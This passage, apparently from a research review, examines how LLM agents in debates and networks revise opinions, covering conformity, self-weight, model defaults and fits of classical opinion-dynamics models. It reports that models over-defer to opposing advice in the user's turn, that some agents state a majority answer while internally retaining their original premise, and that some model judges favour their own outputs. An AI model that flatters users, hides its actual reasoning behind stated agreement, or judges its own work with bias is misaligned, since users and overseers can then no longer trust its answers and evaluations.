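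To test the role of training directly, they also trained five versions of Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change, one for each level of agreement from −2 to 2. The defaults moved in line with the training, and only the version trained on strong disagreement had a negative default among agents assigned that view. This is better evidence than a fitted curve alone that the default comes from what the model has learned, though it covers only one model and one topic.

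### Why Grok's agents stayed apart

Grok's agents were the only ones that did not converge. The distance between them stayed roughly constant over the five rounds, so they kept disagreeing but did not polarise. Grok's fitted interaction strength was about a tenth of Qwen's, and its default had little overall influence.

Interaction was important relative to the biases in both Grok and GPT-4o-mini, the two most capable models in the set. Brockers and colleagues caution that this is partly because these agents moved so little in total. The interaction term can account for a large share of the movement even when the movement is very small.

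Grok may be stable because of the standing instruction to always act and answer as the person in the monologue. A model that follows this instruction closely is constantly reminded of its assigned opinion. Brockers and colleagues' equation has no term for a pull towards an agent's opening opinion, so it cannot be used to separate this pull from a weak response to the partner. It also has no term for an agent giving more weight to support for its current view than to opposition. Any such effect would appear in one of the other terms or in the noise.

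### Opposing and supporting advice

A more direct test of biased assimilation compares how strongly the same model responds to advice for and against its answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran this test with two-option questions about city latitudes in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. The model first chose an answer, and the researchers measured its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options. They then told it that another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had given the same answer or the opposite one. In a neutral condition, they concealed the other model's answer.

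The researchers also varied whether the model could see its own first answer, replacing it with "xx" in half of the trials. Unlike a person, the model then had no memory of its choice, but the researchers still knew what it had chosen and how confident it had been.

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how far the advice should move the model. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, and the adviser is 70% accurate. Opposing advice multiplies the odds by 3/7, which lowers confidence to 0.63, and supporting advice multiplies them by 7/3, which raises it to 0.90. Even an unbiased reasoner's confidence would therefore fall by 0.17 but rise by only 0.10, so comparing the raw changes would be misleading.

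Kumaran and colleagues found that, with its own answer hidden, their main model, Gemma 3 12B, moved 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes after opposing advice and 1.095 times as far after supporting advice. At the average ratio of 2.58, opposing advice in the example would lower the model's confidence from 0.8 to about 0.37, and it would change its answer. Trials in which the correct movement is tiny can inflate such ratios, but average confidence was also further off after opposing advice (0.30 too low) than after supporting advice (0.05 too high).

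| Model | Changed answer after opposing advice, own answer hidden | Changed answer after opposing advice, own answer shown | Movement relative to Bayes' rule, opposing advice | Movement relative to Bayes' rule, supporting advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85% | 39% | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 39% | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 84% | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| o1-preview | 82% | 36% | not measured | not measured |

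The movement ratios in the table, which are for hidden answers, show the reverse of biased assimilation, under which supporting advice should count for more than opposing advice. The models even responded to advice that carried no information. When the adviser was described as 50% accurate, no better than guessing, Gemma 3 12B still abandoned its hidden answer more than half the time if its initial confidence was below 0.77.

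### The effect of seeing one's own answer

Seeing its first answer made a model much less likely to change it. Across all types of advice, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when the answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. Its confidence also rose by about 0.21 on average, although its own answer contained no new information about the city.

In an easier task, Kumaran and colleagues asked the model which of two numbers was even, then replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed that answer in 74.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% when it saw its real answer, so it was not simply copying what it saw. Ownership of the answer seems to matter more, because the effect disappeared when they told the model that the visible first answer came from another language model.

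Gemma 3 12B overreacted to opposing advice even when it could see its first answer. After the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing that answer, its confidence moved twice as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. In the Gemma models, the overreaction and the boost roughly cancelled out, leaving final confidence close to the Bayesian value. In GPT-4o, the overreaction was larger than the boost, and final confidence was 0.25 too low.

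The test for biased assimilation is less complete when the answer is visible, as it usually is in a debate. Confidence was then mostly above 0.9 after supporting advice, so any extra weight given to that advice would have been hard to detect. Kumaran and colleagues report finding no confirmation bias under these conditions and leave open whether it would appear under others.

The boost could also push two agents apart without either of them weighing evidence unevenly. If they favour opposite answers and each becomes more confident when it sees its own answer, the gap between their opinions grows. The experiment measured the boost only once per question and without a second agent, so it does not show whether the boost would recur in every round or last after an opponent replied.

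### Peers or users

All three studies delivered the peer's opinion in the user's turn of the chat, where a model normally receives requests from a person. Developers train models to be helpful, partly by rewarding answers that people prefer, which can make them too ready to agree with users. Kumaran and colleagues suggest such deference as one explanation for the strong response to opposing advice. They doubt it is the whole explanation, because the models did not give supporting advice the same extra weight and held on to their own earlier answers when they could see them.

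Other experiments have produced conflicting results on how much the source matters. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that a user's bare statement of opinion led models to agree, and that the user's stated expertise had a negligible effect. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that models gave human experts more weight than other language models. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) compared the same asserted answer with and without a speaker and concluded that most of the conformity remained without one. If so, part of what looks like social influence is a response to seeing an answer in the prompt.

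Deference would make biased assimilation harder to detect, because it adds weight to opposing messages. A multi-agent system that also passes peers' messages through the user's turn would probably show the same deference, so the measurements may predict its behaviour well even if the cause has been misidentified. They are less useful for predicting the behaviour of systems that deliver those messages in another way.

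The three studies also covered a limited range of models. Dhayalkar's models had at most 9 billion parameters, and no study included a leading model of 2026. Dhayalkar's results do not vary simply with model size, since populations of Qwen2.5-7B came to believe false claims that populations of Qwen2.5-3B rejected. GPT-4o-mini and Grok changed their opinions only slightly in conversation, which suggests that stronger models may hold assigned opinions more firmly, but those two differ from the others in training as well as capability.

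A peer's number or bare answer also leaves out the arguments that biased assimilation is supposed to act on. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) tested a peer's answer and reasoning separately and found that the answer alone multiplied the odds of adopting the peer's view by about 1.8, compared with 3.7 for the reasoning alone. Swapping the labels on two unchanged texts, so that the peer's response appeared as the agent's own and vice versa, had a much larger effect than changing their order.

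## Own answer against peers' answers in debate

In most debates between language models, the questions have right answers and each agent picks one option rather than giving a number. Two agents that disagree are already as far apart as the measure allows, so these debates can't show opinions becoming more extreme. They do show how often an agent keeps its answer when a peer disagrees, and whether the disagreement lasts.

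### Following a peer or repeating oneself

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, looked at exchanges in which an agent and its peer had just given different answers. They define conformity as the share of these exchanges in which the agent then switches to the peer's answer, and obstinacy as the share in which it repeats its own. The two shares can sum to less than one because the agent may switch to a third answer.

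In the experiments, groups of five copies of a model debated four sets of questions, from school maths to graduate-level science, and each agent read one peer's response. The standard prompt labelled one response as the agent's own most recent opinion and the other as another agent's. An anonymous version presented both, in random order, as the opinions of unnamed agents. The table gives the results for medical exam questions after one round.

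| Model | Conformity, labels shown | Obstinacy, labels shown | Conformity, no labels | Obstinacy, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

With labels, agents followed the peer more often than they repeated their own answer in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. The two exceptions were Mistral-7B on medicine and Mistral-7B on school maths. Without labels, conformity and obstinacy were within 0.1 of each other in 17 of the 20 combinations.

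Choi and colleagues explain this with a simple model. An agent has some belief $\alpha$ in each possible answer. It adds a weight $w_{\text{own}}$ to the answer it gave last and $w_{\text{peer}}$ to the answer its peer gave, then picks each answer with a probability proportional to its total. If A is the sum of these totals over all answers, then

$$\text{conformity} - \text{obstinacy} = \frac{(\alpha_{\text{peer}}-\alpha_{\text{own}}) + (w_{\text{peer}}-w_{\text{own}})}{A}$$

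When the agents are copies of one model, the difference in belief is as likely to favour one side as the other, so it averages out. Any remaining gap comes from how an agent weights the two answers, and without labels it has no basis for weighting them differently.

Conformity and obstinacy can also be expressed as self-weights in the averaging rule, because an agent that repeats its answer with probability p and otherwise copies its peer behaves on average like an agent with a self-weight of p. Excluding third answers, Qwen2.5-32B's self-weight on the medical questions was 0.19 with labels and 0.49 without. People's self-weight after one piece of advice was about 0.5 to 0.75, so most of the labelled agents favoured themselves less than people do.

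This deference was not very selective. On the medical questions, wrong peers led Qwen2.5-32B to abandon a right answer 64% less often once the labels were removed, but right peers corrected it only 15% less often.

However, the two prompts differ in more than their labels. In the labelled version, the agent's own response always comes first, and the closing instruction to consider "these agents' opinions" comes right after the peer's response. An agent could read this as a request to consider the peer's opinion in particular, whereas in the anonymous version the same words cover both responses.

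### Changes that need no peer

An agent may also drop its answer just because it is prompted again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured this with five GPT-4o agents on multiple-choice questions from many subjects. They kept the 1,040 questions on which the agents' first answers differed, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs. They then queried each agent from the same first answer under three separate conditions: reconsidering alone, seeing the other agents' answers, and seeing those answers with the reasoning behind them.

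| Response | Pairs | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed when reconsidering alone | 1,923 (37%) | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Kept its answer alone, but took a peer's on seeing the answers | 960 (18%) | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Took a peer's answer only after reading the reasoning | 487 (9%) | 166 | 146 | 175 |
| Other changes | 143 (3%) | | | |
| Never changed | 1,687 (32%) | | | |

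When agents reconsidered alone, they kept 3,277 answers, but they switched 29% of these to a peer's answer after seeing what their peers had chosen. Agents changed 2,436 answers in total after seeing their peers' choices, and 55% of these also changed when the agent reconsidered alone. Counting every change as peer influence could therefore overstate that influence by a factor of up to 2.5.

Models vary widely in how often they change their answers without seeing peers' answers. On the same benchmark, the rate was 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus. The rate also depends on the wording of the prompt. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o changed 9% of its answers when simply asked to answer again and 17% when asked to reconsider. Choi and colleagues had no control condition without peers, so their conformity figures probably include some agents that would have reached the peer's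 answer on their own. This is especially likely among copies of one model, because they share a default answer.

After adjusting for how many peers supported an agent's first answer, Hao and colleagues also found that peers moved agents towards right answers more easily than away from them. On seeing their peers' answers, about 33% of wrong agents with at least one correct peer switched to the right answer, while about 24% of right agents switched to a wrong one. A pull towards the right answer works against polarisation, as in the earlier example where steady evidence brought both camps to the same side. Debates about questions with right answers are therefore less likely to show it.

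### Arguments against one's own answer

Biased assimilation predicts that an agent will discount arguments against its current answer. Hao and colleagues tested part of this by telling an agent that it had given the right answer, then showing it one peer with a wrong answer. The peer stated the answer, asserted that it was correct, added general text that didn't help solve the problem, or gave a plausible but wrong argument.

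| Peer's message | GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64% | 20% | 23% |
| Answer asserted to be correct | 65% | 24% | 38% |
| Answer with empty reasoning | 78% | 12% | 36% |
| Answer with a plausible wrong argument | 87% | 37% | 54% |

The overall levels are not typical, because the researchers chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. The differences between messages are more informative. A plausible opposing argument persuaded all three models more often than a bare answer did, so reasons against their own view had some effect on them.

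DeepSeek-V4-Flash was less likely to adopt the wrong answer when that answer came with empty reasoning, which suggests that it examined the text. It might reject an equally empty argument for its own answer, so this alone is not bias. The experiment included no arguments for the models' own answers, so it can't show whether the models applied a double standard.

### Where an agent's self-weight comes from

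*Who Convinced Whom?* tests the effect of labels more directly by swapping the "own" and "peer" labels. In debates between three agents, the researchers forced an immediate answer after each swap and compared the probabilities of the two options. The swap shifted the odds towards the text newly labelled "own" by a factor of 2.1 in Qwen3.5-9B, 3.0 in Llama-3.1-8B and 3.7 in Gemma-4-E4B. Changing where the agent's own response appeared in the prompt shifted the odds by at most about 3%.

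Choi and colleagues found the opposite tendency, even in Llama-3.1-8B, which both studies tested. The order of the responses is unlikely to explain the conflict, because it mattered little here. Timing might explain it, though neither study tested this. The swap experiment read the answer before the agent had written anything, whereas Choi and colleagues let agents reason first. In one of their transcripts, a Llama agent worked through a medical case, called its original answer the correct choice, and then switched in the final paragraph, citing the other agent's opinion. An answer forced at the start would miss a late switch like this. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, the forced answer matched the eventual one in only 52% of the cases where Llama changed its mind during debate.

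In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) removed the agent's answer rather than its label. An agent first completed a factual statement, such as one asking for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. Three scripted peers then gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent completed the statement again. The test used only facts that the model knew and had just answered correctly. In some runs the agent's first answer stayed visible, in others "(answer submitted)" replaced it, and in others the agent heard its peers before giving any answer.

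| Model | Yielded, own answer visible | Yielded, own answer hidden | Yielded, no earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 62% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 60% |

Hiding the answer made three of the models yield more, and Qwen3.5-4B went from almost never yielding to almost always yielding. Llama yielded less. Its prompt also had a different format, with the peers' statements in the user's turn of a chat, while the other models continued a plain transcript, so the difference could come from the format as well as the model.

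These results suggest that an agent's apparent attachment to its answer has two sources. One is the text of that answer in the prompt, marked as the agent's own. This works like self-weight if the prompt shows only the latest answer, and could also act as an anchor if the first answer stays in the prompt. The other is the question itself, which pulls the agent towards the model default because the model can work out the same answer from it again.

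The prompt designer therefore partly determines how much weight agents give their own answers. Two groups of agents built on the same model could differ in how readily they adopt their peers' answers, depending on whether the prompt shows agents their own previous answers and how it labels them.

### Stated and internal agreement

Ni and Zou also examined what happened inside the models when agents yielded. To answer the Sagrada Familia question, a model has to identify Spain, a word that never appears in the conversation. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates from a model's intermediate layers which words it is close to producing. They checked how often an unstated premise like this one ranked among the top 100 entries in a vocabulary of more than 128,000, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated control.

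When agents that yielded could see their own earlier answers, they still represented the original premise more often than the control, by 85 percentage points in Qwen3.5-4B, 22 in Qwen3.6-27B, 24 in Gemma and only 3 in Llama. When those answers were hidden, the difference was 25 to 43 points in all four models, so the agents were not just reading the premise back from their earlier answers. Nearly all the agents that yielded were answering questions about birthplaces and universities rather than capitals.

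In the two Qwen models, the premise could still affect the answer. When the researchers pushed the model's internal state towards the premise, the original answer became the most likely one in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% for a control premise. These figures are for the push strength that worked best, which the researchers chose afterwards. The same intervention had no effect in Gemma or Llama.

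An agent may represent a premise without believing it. Agents that yielded also represented the premise behind their peers' answer more often than agents that had only heard that answer mentioned, so both views may have been present. A low reading for the original premise doesn't prove persuasion either, because that premise also became hard to detect in most models when a coordinator ordered agents to report a wrong answer, although nobody had argued against the premise. However, the experiment shows that an agent can state the majority's answer while still computing the basis for its own, and a researcher who records only answers would count that agent as fully converted.

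Agreement can also overstate how much independent support an answer has. *Who Convinced Whom?* estimated this from ρ, the correlation between agents' correctness on the same question. Three agents are then worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1+2\rho}$$

independent voters. The value is 3 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. On questions where the agents had disagreed at first, twelve rounds of debate left the equivalent of 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters. Agents that reconsidered alone for as many rounds retained 1.70 to 2.10.

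By the twelfth round, 94 to 99% of the groups that had initially disagreed were unanimous, compared with about 36% of groups whose members reconsidered alone. Debate also raised the share of unanimous wrong answers by 3 to 7 percentage points after three rounds. Groups that started split two to one and ended unanimous adopted the original majority's answer in 73 to 83% of cases.

The agents' stated answers clearly ended in consensus, not polarisation. This is evidence against very strong biased assimilation, but weaker evidence against milder forms, which can also lead to agreement in a small group whose members all read each other's answers.

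### Models that prefer their own output

Some systems ask agents to score or choose among answers, including their own. A model that overrates its own output would then be directly using its own view to decide how much weight to give its peers' answers.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, and the quality of the answer did not explain the difference. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which compares model judges with human ratings in several languages, also found that in most pairings of a judge with a model from the same family, the judge showed excess preference for that model.

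Other work finds a weaker effect. *M-GATE* (2026) controlled for quality in its translation tests and found the preference mainly in Google's judge; it was negligible or not significant in Anthropic's and OpenAI's. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four earlier studies and attributed an average of 90% of the measured preference to judges' uncertainty. A judge that can't tell which answer is better will often pick its own by chance, which can look like bias.

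*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed choices between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, films and research papers. The five models, which date from 2024 or earlier, all strongly preferred model-written text. After accounting for that preference and for each model's general appeal to the judges, a model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, which was not statistically significant. Żatuchin runs a company with a commercial interest in the question, but the analysis uses public data. Overall, the preference for one's own text looks real in some judges and small or absent in many others.

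How such a preference would affect a debate depends on what triggers it. If a model adds a fixed bonus to anything it recognises as its own, the preference acts as self-weight. The effect of the "own" label in *Who Convinced Whom?* fits this description.

A preference for familiar writing would be closer to similarity weighting, but based on style rather than opinion. Żatuchin reviews several studies in which judges favoured models from their own family by roughly 3 to 12 percentage points. In a group of identical copies, every agent's message would get much the same bonus, so no side would gain. In a mixed group, the bonus could help form camps if model families also tended to hold different views.

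Familiarity probably does not fully explain self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared texts that the judges found about equally predictable. Among the most predictable texts, self-preference remained clear on coding tasks, with a ratio of 1.48 (1 means no preference), but almost disappeared on health questions, at 1.03.

The preference counts as biased assimilation only if a judge rates a text more highly because it supports the judge's current answer, whoever wrote it. This is hard to separate from a preference for the judge's own writing, because a model's own text usually argues for what the model already believes. Żatuchin raises this problem with an earlier experiment in which models answered questions using two passages and tended to favour the one they had written. That passage restated the model's own belief, so either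 its authorship or its conclusion could explain the preference.

An experiment could separate self-weight from biased assimilation by giving a judge two of its own texts and two of a peer's, with one of each pair supporting the judge's current answer and the other opposing it. It would be evidence of self-weight if the judge rated its own texts higher regardless of which side they took, and of biased assimilation if it rated the supporting texts higher regardless of who wrote them. In a debate where every agent reads all the others and gives each peer equal weight, only biased assimilation could drive opinions further apart.

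## Fitting the classical models to networks of language models

Single exchanges and debates show how an agent responds to one message or one disagreement. Researchers estimate how much self-weight, anchoring and the other mechanisms contribute over a whole discussion by recording every agent's opinion in every round and finding the weights in a classical model that best reproduce those opinions.

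Two studies from 2026 fitted classical models to networks of language models, and their results seem to disagree. In one, the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which anchors each agent to its opening opinion, closely matched the behaviour of small groups of agents. In the other, anchoring hardly mattered, and a pull towards the language model's default opinion explained most of the change in agents' opinions. The difference matters for polarisation because, of the two, only anchoring keeps opposed agents apart.

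### A close fit in small groups

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, studied groups of four to eight agents answering multiple-choice questions, half testing common sense and half asking which software tool suited a request. The agents ran on six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B. Each agent first answered alone, giving a probability for each of five options, and then read its neighbours' answers and reasoning for ten rounds. One agent in every group had instructions to defend a wrong answer throughout.

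The researchers fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen model to the agents' reported probabilities afterwards, separately for each question. The agents did no averaging themselves. The fitted model accounted for 85 to 98% of the variation in those probabilities, depending on the language model and the task. When the researchers fitted it only to rounds 0 to 7 and used it to predict rounds 8 to 10, it still accounted for 77 to 97%.

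These figures are easier to achieve than they look. Most of the variation is between the option an agent favours and the four it rejects, so a model that gets the favourite right scores well. If an agent puts 0.96 on one option and 0.01 on each of the others, and the model predicts 0.86 and 0.035, the prediction is off by 0.10 on the favoured option but still accounts for 98% of the variation. Predicting the last three rounds is also easy if the group has already settled, and Abedini and colleagues note that groups usually settle in fewer than ten rounds. A forecast that nothing changes after round 7 would be a useful comparison.

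A good fit to the Friedkin-Johnsen model also doesn't show that anchoring is strong, because the model becomes plain averaging when the anchoring strength is zero. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) fitted both models to groups of agents. The Friedkin-Johnsen model matched every type of agent reasonably well except Mistral Large, but plain averaging also matched agents built on Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek V3.

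### A shared default in larger networks

In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues compared rival models of how opinions change. They ran networks of 30 agents that posted about climate change, vaccines or gun control. The agents used versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They assigned each agent one of five opening opinions from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement), and a classifier scored the posts on the same scale.

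Their fullest model combines four influences on an agent's next opinion:

$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_{\text{self}}\,x_i(t) + \lambda_{\text{peer}}\,\bar{x}_i(t) + \lambda_0\,x_i(0) + \lambda_m\,m$$

Here $\bar{x}_i$ is the average opinion of the agents that agent i reads, m is the default, and the four weights sum to one. The model can also include similarity weighting, which multiplies a peer's weight by $e^{-\gamma d}$, where d is the distance between the agent's opinion and the peer's. Leaving out different parts gives eight models in all. For each language model and topic, the researchers fitted all eight to 24 runs and tested them on eight new runs.

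The table shows the error in the predicted average opinion on gun control, added up over a run.

| Model of opinion change | Gemma 3 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1.37 | 2.87 | 1.50 |
| Averaging and anchoring | 1.37 | 2.87 | 1.50 |
| Averaging, anchoring and similarity weighting | 1.37 | 2.69 | 1.44 |
| Averaging, anchoring and default | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| All of these | 1.05 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
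| Self-weight and default, no peers | 1.08 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Adding the default cut this error by up to 88% across the three topics, with the largest reduction for Llama on vaccines. Anchoring made almost no difference, and its weight never exceeded 0.04. Similarity weighting reduced the error by up to 15% in models without a default but changed it by no more than about 2% in models with one, so it had probably been compensating for the missing default.

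The last row shows that the peers contributed little. A model in which agents never read each other predicted the average almost as well as the fullest model, and slightly better for Qwen. But peer influence was not always negligible. Its fitted weight ranged from 0.004 for Llama on gun control to 0.17 for Qwen on vaccines.

None of the eight models included biased assimilation, and the small role of similarity weighting doesn't rule it out.

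### Working through one fit

The fitted weights for gun control predict where two opposed camps will end up if half the agents start at −1, half start at 1, and each agent reads a representative mix of views from both camps.

| Model | Self | Peers | Anchoring | Default weight | Default position | Final opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.662 | 0.165 | 0.002 | 0.172 | 0.40 | 0.39 and 0.40 |
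| Llama 3.1 | 0.669 | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.289 | 0.85 | 0.64 and 0.87 |
| Qwen3 | 0.680 | 0.051 | 0 | 0.269 | 0.64 | both 0.64 |

For Llama, the default contributes 0.2891 × 0.8513 = 0.2461 in every round. The opening opinions average zero, so their contributions cancel in the group average, which settles at 0.2461/(0.0383 + 0.2891), or about 0.75. Each agent's final opinion is then

$$x_i^* = \frac{0.0041 \times 0.75 + 0.0383\,x_i(0) + 0.2461}{0.0041 + 0.0383 + 0.2891}$$

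An agent that opened at 1 ends near 0.87, and one that opened at −1 ends near 0.64. On a scale from 0 to 1, these are about 0.93 and 0.82. The gap on the original scale shrinks from 2 to 0.23, so the agents nearly agree, but far from the opening average of zero.

The agents have not persuaded each other. Shifting the peer weight to self-weight would leave the camps at 0.63 and 0.87, almost the same as before. They would also end there if each camp read only its own members, so homophily has almost no effect in this fit. Shifting the default's weight to self-weight instead would leave the camps near −0.90 and 0.90. Anchoring is weak, but peer influence is even weaker, so anchoring would dominate without the default.

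These results are hard to reconcile with strong biased assimilation. Under Dandekar and colleagues' rule, an agent at the end of the scale never moves, but in the fit the opposing camp starts at one end and moves more than four fifths of the way to the other.

The fit describes the average opinion better than the spread, and polarisation depends on the spread. Adding the default to the Friedkin-Johnsen model raised the error in the predicted variance by 6 to 21% in all nine combinations of language model and topic. One possible reason is that agents posted at random moments, and an agent that did not post during an interval kept its previous score. If two thirds of the agents were silent in each interval, this alone would produce a self-weight of about 0.67.

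Agents that have not yet posted could also make a sudden change look gradual. In the Llama fit, agents that open at −1 average −0.46 after one round. The average would be the same if two thirds of them had not yet posted and still counted as −1, while the rest had written posts scoring about 0.63. Opinions among these agents would then be far more spread out than the fit implies, and many agents would have abandoned their assigned opinion in their first post, much as Llama did in Brockers and colleagues' vaccination example.

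The classifier may also account for part of the default. Probine and colleagues compared its scores with their own ratings of 100 posts by Llama agents about climate change. The classifier recognised strong agreement well but was less reliable on sceptical posts. If it tends to score hedged scepticism as neutral, agents that keep their assigned view will appear to drift. The researchers therefore describe the default term as a summary of several possible effects, including training, prompts and measurement, rather than a trait of the model.

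### Why the fits disagree

The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that the opening opinions came from different sources. Abedini and colleagues let agents form their own, so an agent's first answer was already close to its model's default answer. Probine and colleagues assigned opening opinions across the whole scale, often far from the default.

Rearranging the last two terms of the fullest model shows why this matters:

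$$\lambda_0\,x_i(0) + \lambda_m\,m = (\lambda_0+\lambda_m)\,x_i(0) + \lambda_m\,[m - x_i(0)]$$

If an agent starts at the default, the final bracket is zero. Both pulls are then towards the same opinion, and the data determine only their combined strength. With Llama's gun-control weights, the final term is 0.54 for an agent assigned −1, but only about 0.01 for an agent that chose 0.80 for itself. A researcher who fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen model to agents like the second would estimate an anchoring strength of about 0.33, although the true value was 0.04. Abedini and colleagues define an agent's prior belief as its "pre-trained bias or system prompt or a mixture thereof", and do not claim to separate the two.

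This explanation fits both sets of results, but testing it would require running the same model on the same questions, both with opening answers the agents choose and with assigned ones. If this explanation is right, anchoring should look strong when agents choose their openings and weak when openings are assigned. Even a chosen opening probably doesn't fully match the model's default, since Pokharel and Dantu's agents also formed their own first answers and the fitted anchors still differed from them.

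The scripted agent probably improved the first fit, because it defended the same answer in every round and the Friedkin-Johnsen model can reproduce that exactly with a fully anchored agent. If the reported fit included the scripted agent's opinions, they made up between an eighth and a quarter of the total. In a group of four where each agent accounted for an equal share of the variation, matching the scripted agent perfectly would raise the share of variation explained from 80% for the other three to 85% overall.

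The instructions to the other agents also resembled the model. Some told an agent to move 70 to 80% of the way towards a peer that gave any reasoning. Others told it to move 30 to 40% if the peer exposed a real gap in its argument, or to keep its probabilities unchanged unless the peer proved it wrong. An agent that follows these instructions will update its probabilities much as a weighted average would. The good fit therefore partly shows that language models can follow an averaging rule, and it shows less about how they revise their opinions without one.

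In the second study, the prompts should have strengthened anchoring. Before every post, the prompt repeated the agent's assigned stance, in words such as "I am a social media user who is completely opposed to the statement", as its "stable perspective" and included its recent justifications. The low anchoring weight is more convincing because it appeared despite these reminders. But the reminders may also have reduced the influence of peers, so the weight on peers could be higher in a discussion without reminders.

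The fitting methods also differed. Abedini and colleagues could choose new weights for each question, whereas Probine and colleagues used one set of weights for all the runs on a topic and tested it on new runs. Fitting each question separately can hide a default, because a different combination of anchoring and peer influence can account for each group's tendency. A common set of weights must fit groups that started with different opinions, which makes it easier to detect when they move toward the same one.

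Fitting can detect anchoring. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents a separate numerical belief with a prescribed degree of stubbornness, while the language model handled the communication. The fits ranked the degrees of stubbornness correctly for all four language models tested, but underestimated them. The 0.04 may therefore also be an underestimate, although the two set-ups differ too much to correct for it.

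The same work found that language models distort opinions when they put them into words. Llama shifted them downwards, and Claude exaggerated negative ones. Suppose agents give half their weight to their peers, and each message reads 0.05 lower than its sender intended. Under plain averaging, the group's opinion falls by 0.025 per round, or from 0.8 to 0.3 in 20 rounds, so a small error in communication can look like a strong default. With an anchoring strength of 0.2, the opinion stops falling at 0.7.

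The default may also depend on contact with opponents. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026), a population of Llama agents moved towards the positive side even when only 30% started there, if agents mostly met opponents. When agents met only their own side, both sides largely kept their positions, though some agents drifted towards the middle. A default that acted equally on every agent would have moved the negative side in both cases. Llama's near-zero peer weight on gun control may therefore not hold in other set-ups.

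### A minority that never changes its mind

Another way to compare the models is to include a minority whose opinion is fixed, because anchoring limits how far that minority can move everyone else. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026) ran ten-round discussions among 50 Llama 3.2 agents that all read each other. Opinions ranged from −2 to 2. Between 0 and 10 agents stayed at 2 throughout and wrote new arguments each round. The others started at −1, 0 or 1 and could move at most one step per round.

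The researchers compared the results with a Friedkin-Johnsen model in which they assumed, rather than fitted, an anchoring strength of 0.5 for ordinary agents. The table shows how far the average ordinary agent moved, with an extra column for the same model at an anchoring strength of 0.04.

| Fixed agents | Model, anchoring 0.5 | Model, anchoring 0.04 | AI safety | Vaccines | Immigration | Climate |
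|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 1.01 | 1.15 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.37 | 1.22 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.88 | 1.51 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.55 | 1.49 | 1.89 | 1.91 | 1.92 |

Berjawi and colleagues conclude that language models amplify the influence of a minority. But on AI safety regulation, most of the difference between the experiment and the averaging model disappears when anchoring is weak. With an anchoring strength of 0.04, averaging predicts almost the same movement as the experiment showed for six or ten fixed agents, and more than it showed for two. Plain averaging therefore predicts large shifts towards a fixed minority, so explaining them requires no special effect of language.

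On the other three topics, the agents moved 0.66 to 0.78 towards the fixed minority's side even in runs without that minority. The minority's influence is hard to isolate because it pushed the agents in the direction they already moved by default. A test with the fixed agents at −2 would help, because they would then push against the default.

A fixed minority had less influence in Dhayalkar's simulations than in Berjawi and colleagues'. In Dhayalkar's, a fixed tenth of the population moved the average by at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by only about 0.03 for two of the models. A fixed 8% moved Berjawi and colleagues' agents by 0.07 to 0.22, and a fixed 12% by 0.19 to 0.30, after subtracting the drift that occurred without a minority and converting to the same scale. Their agents read every fixed agent's arguments in every round, while Dhayalkar's read a single number from one neighbour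 at a time. The models and topics also differed, so the comparison doesn't show which difference gave the minority more influence.

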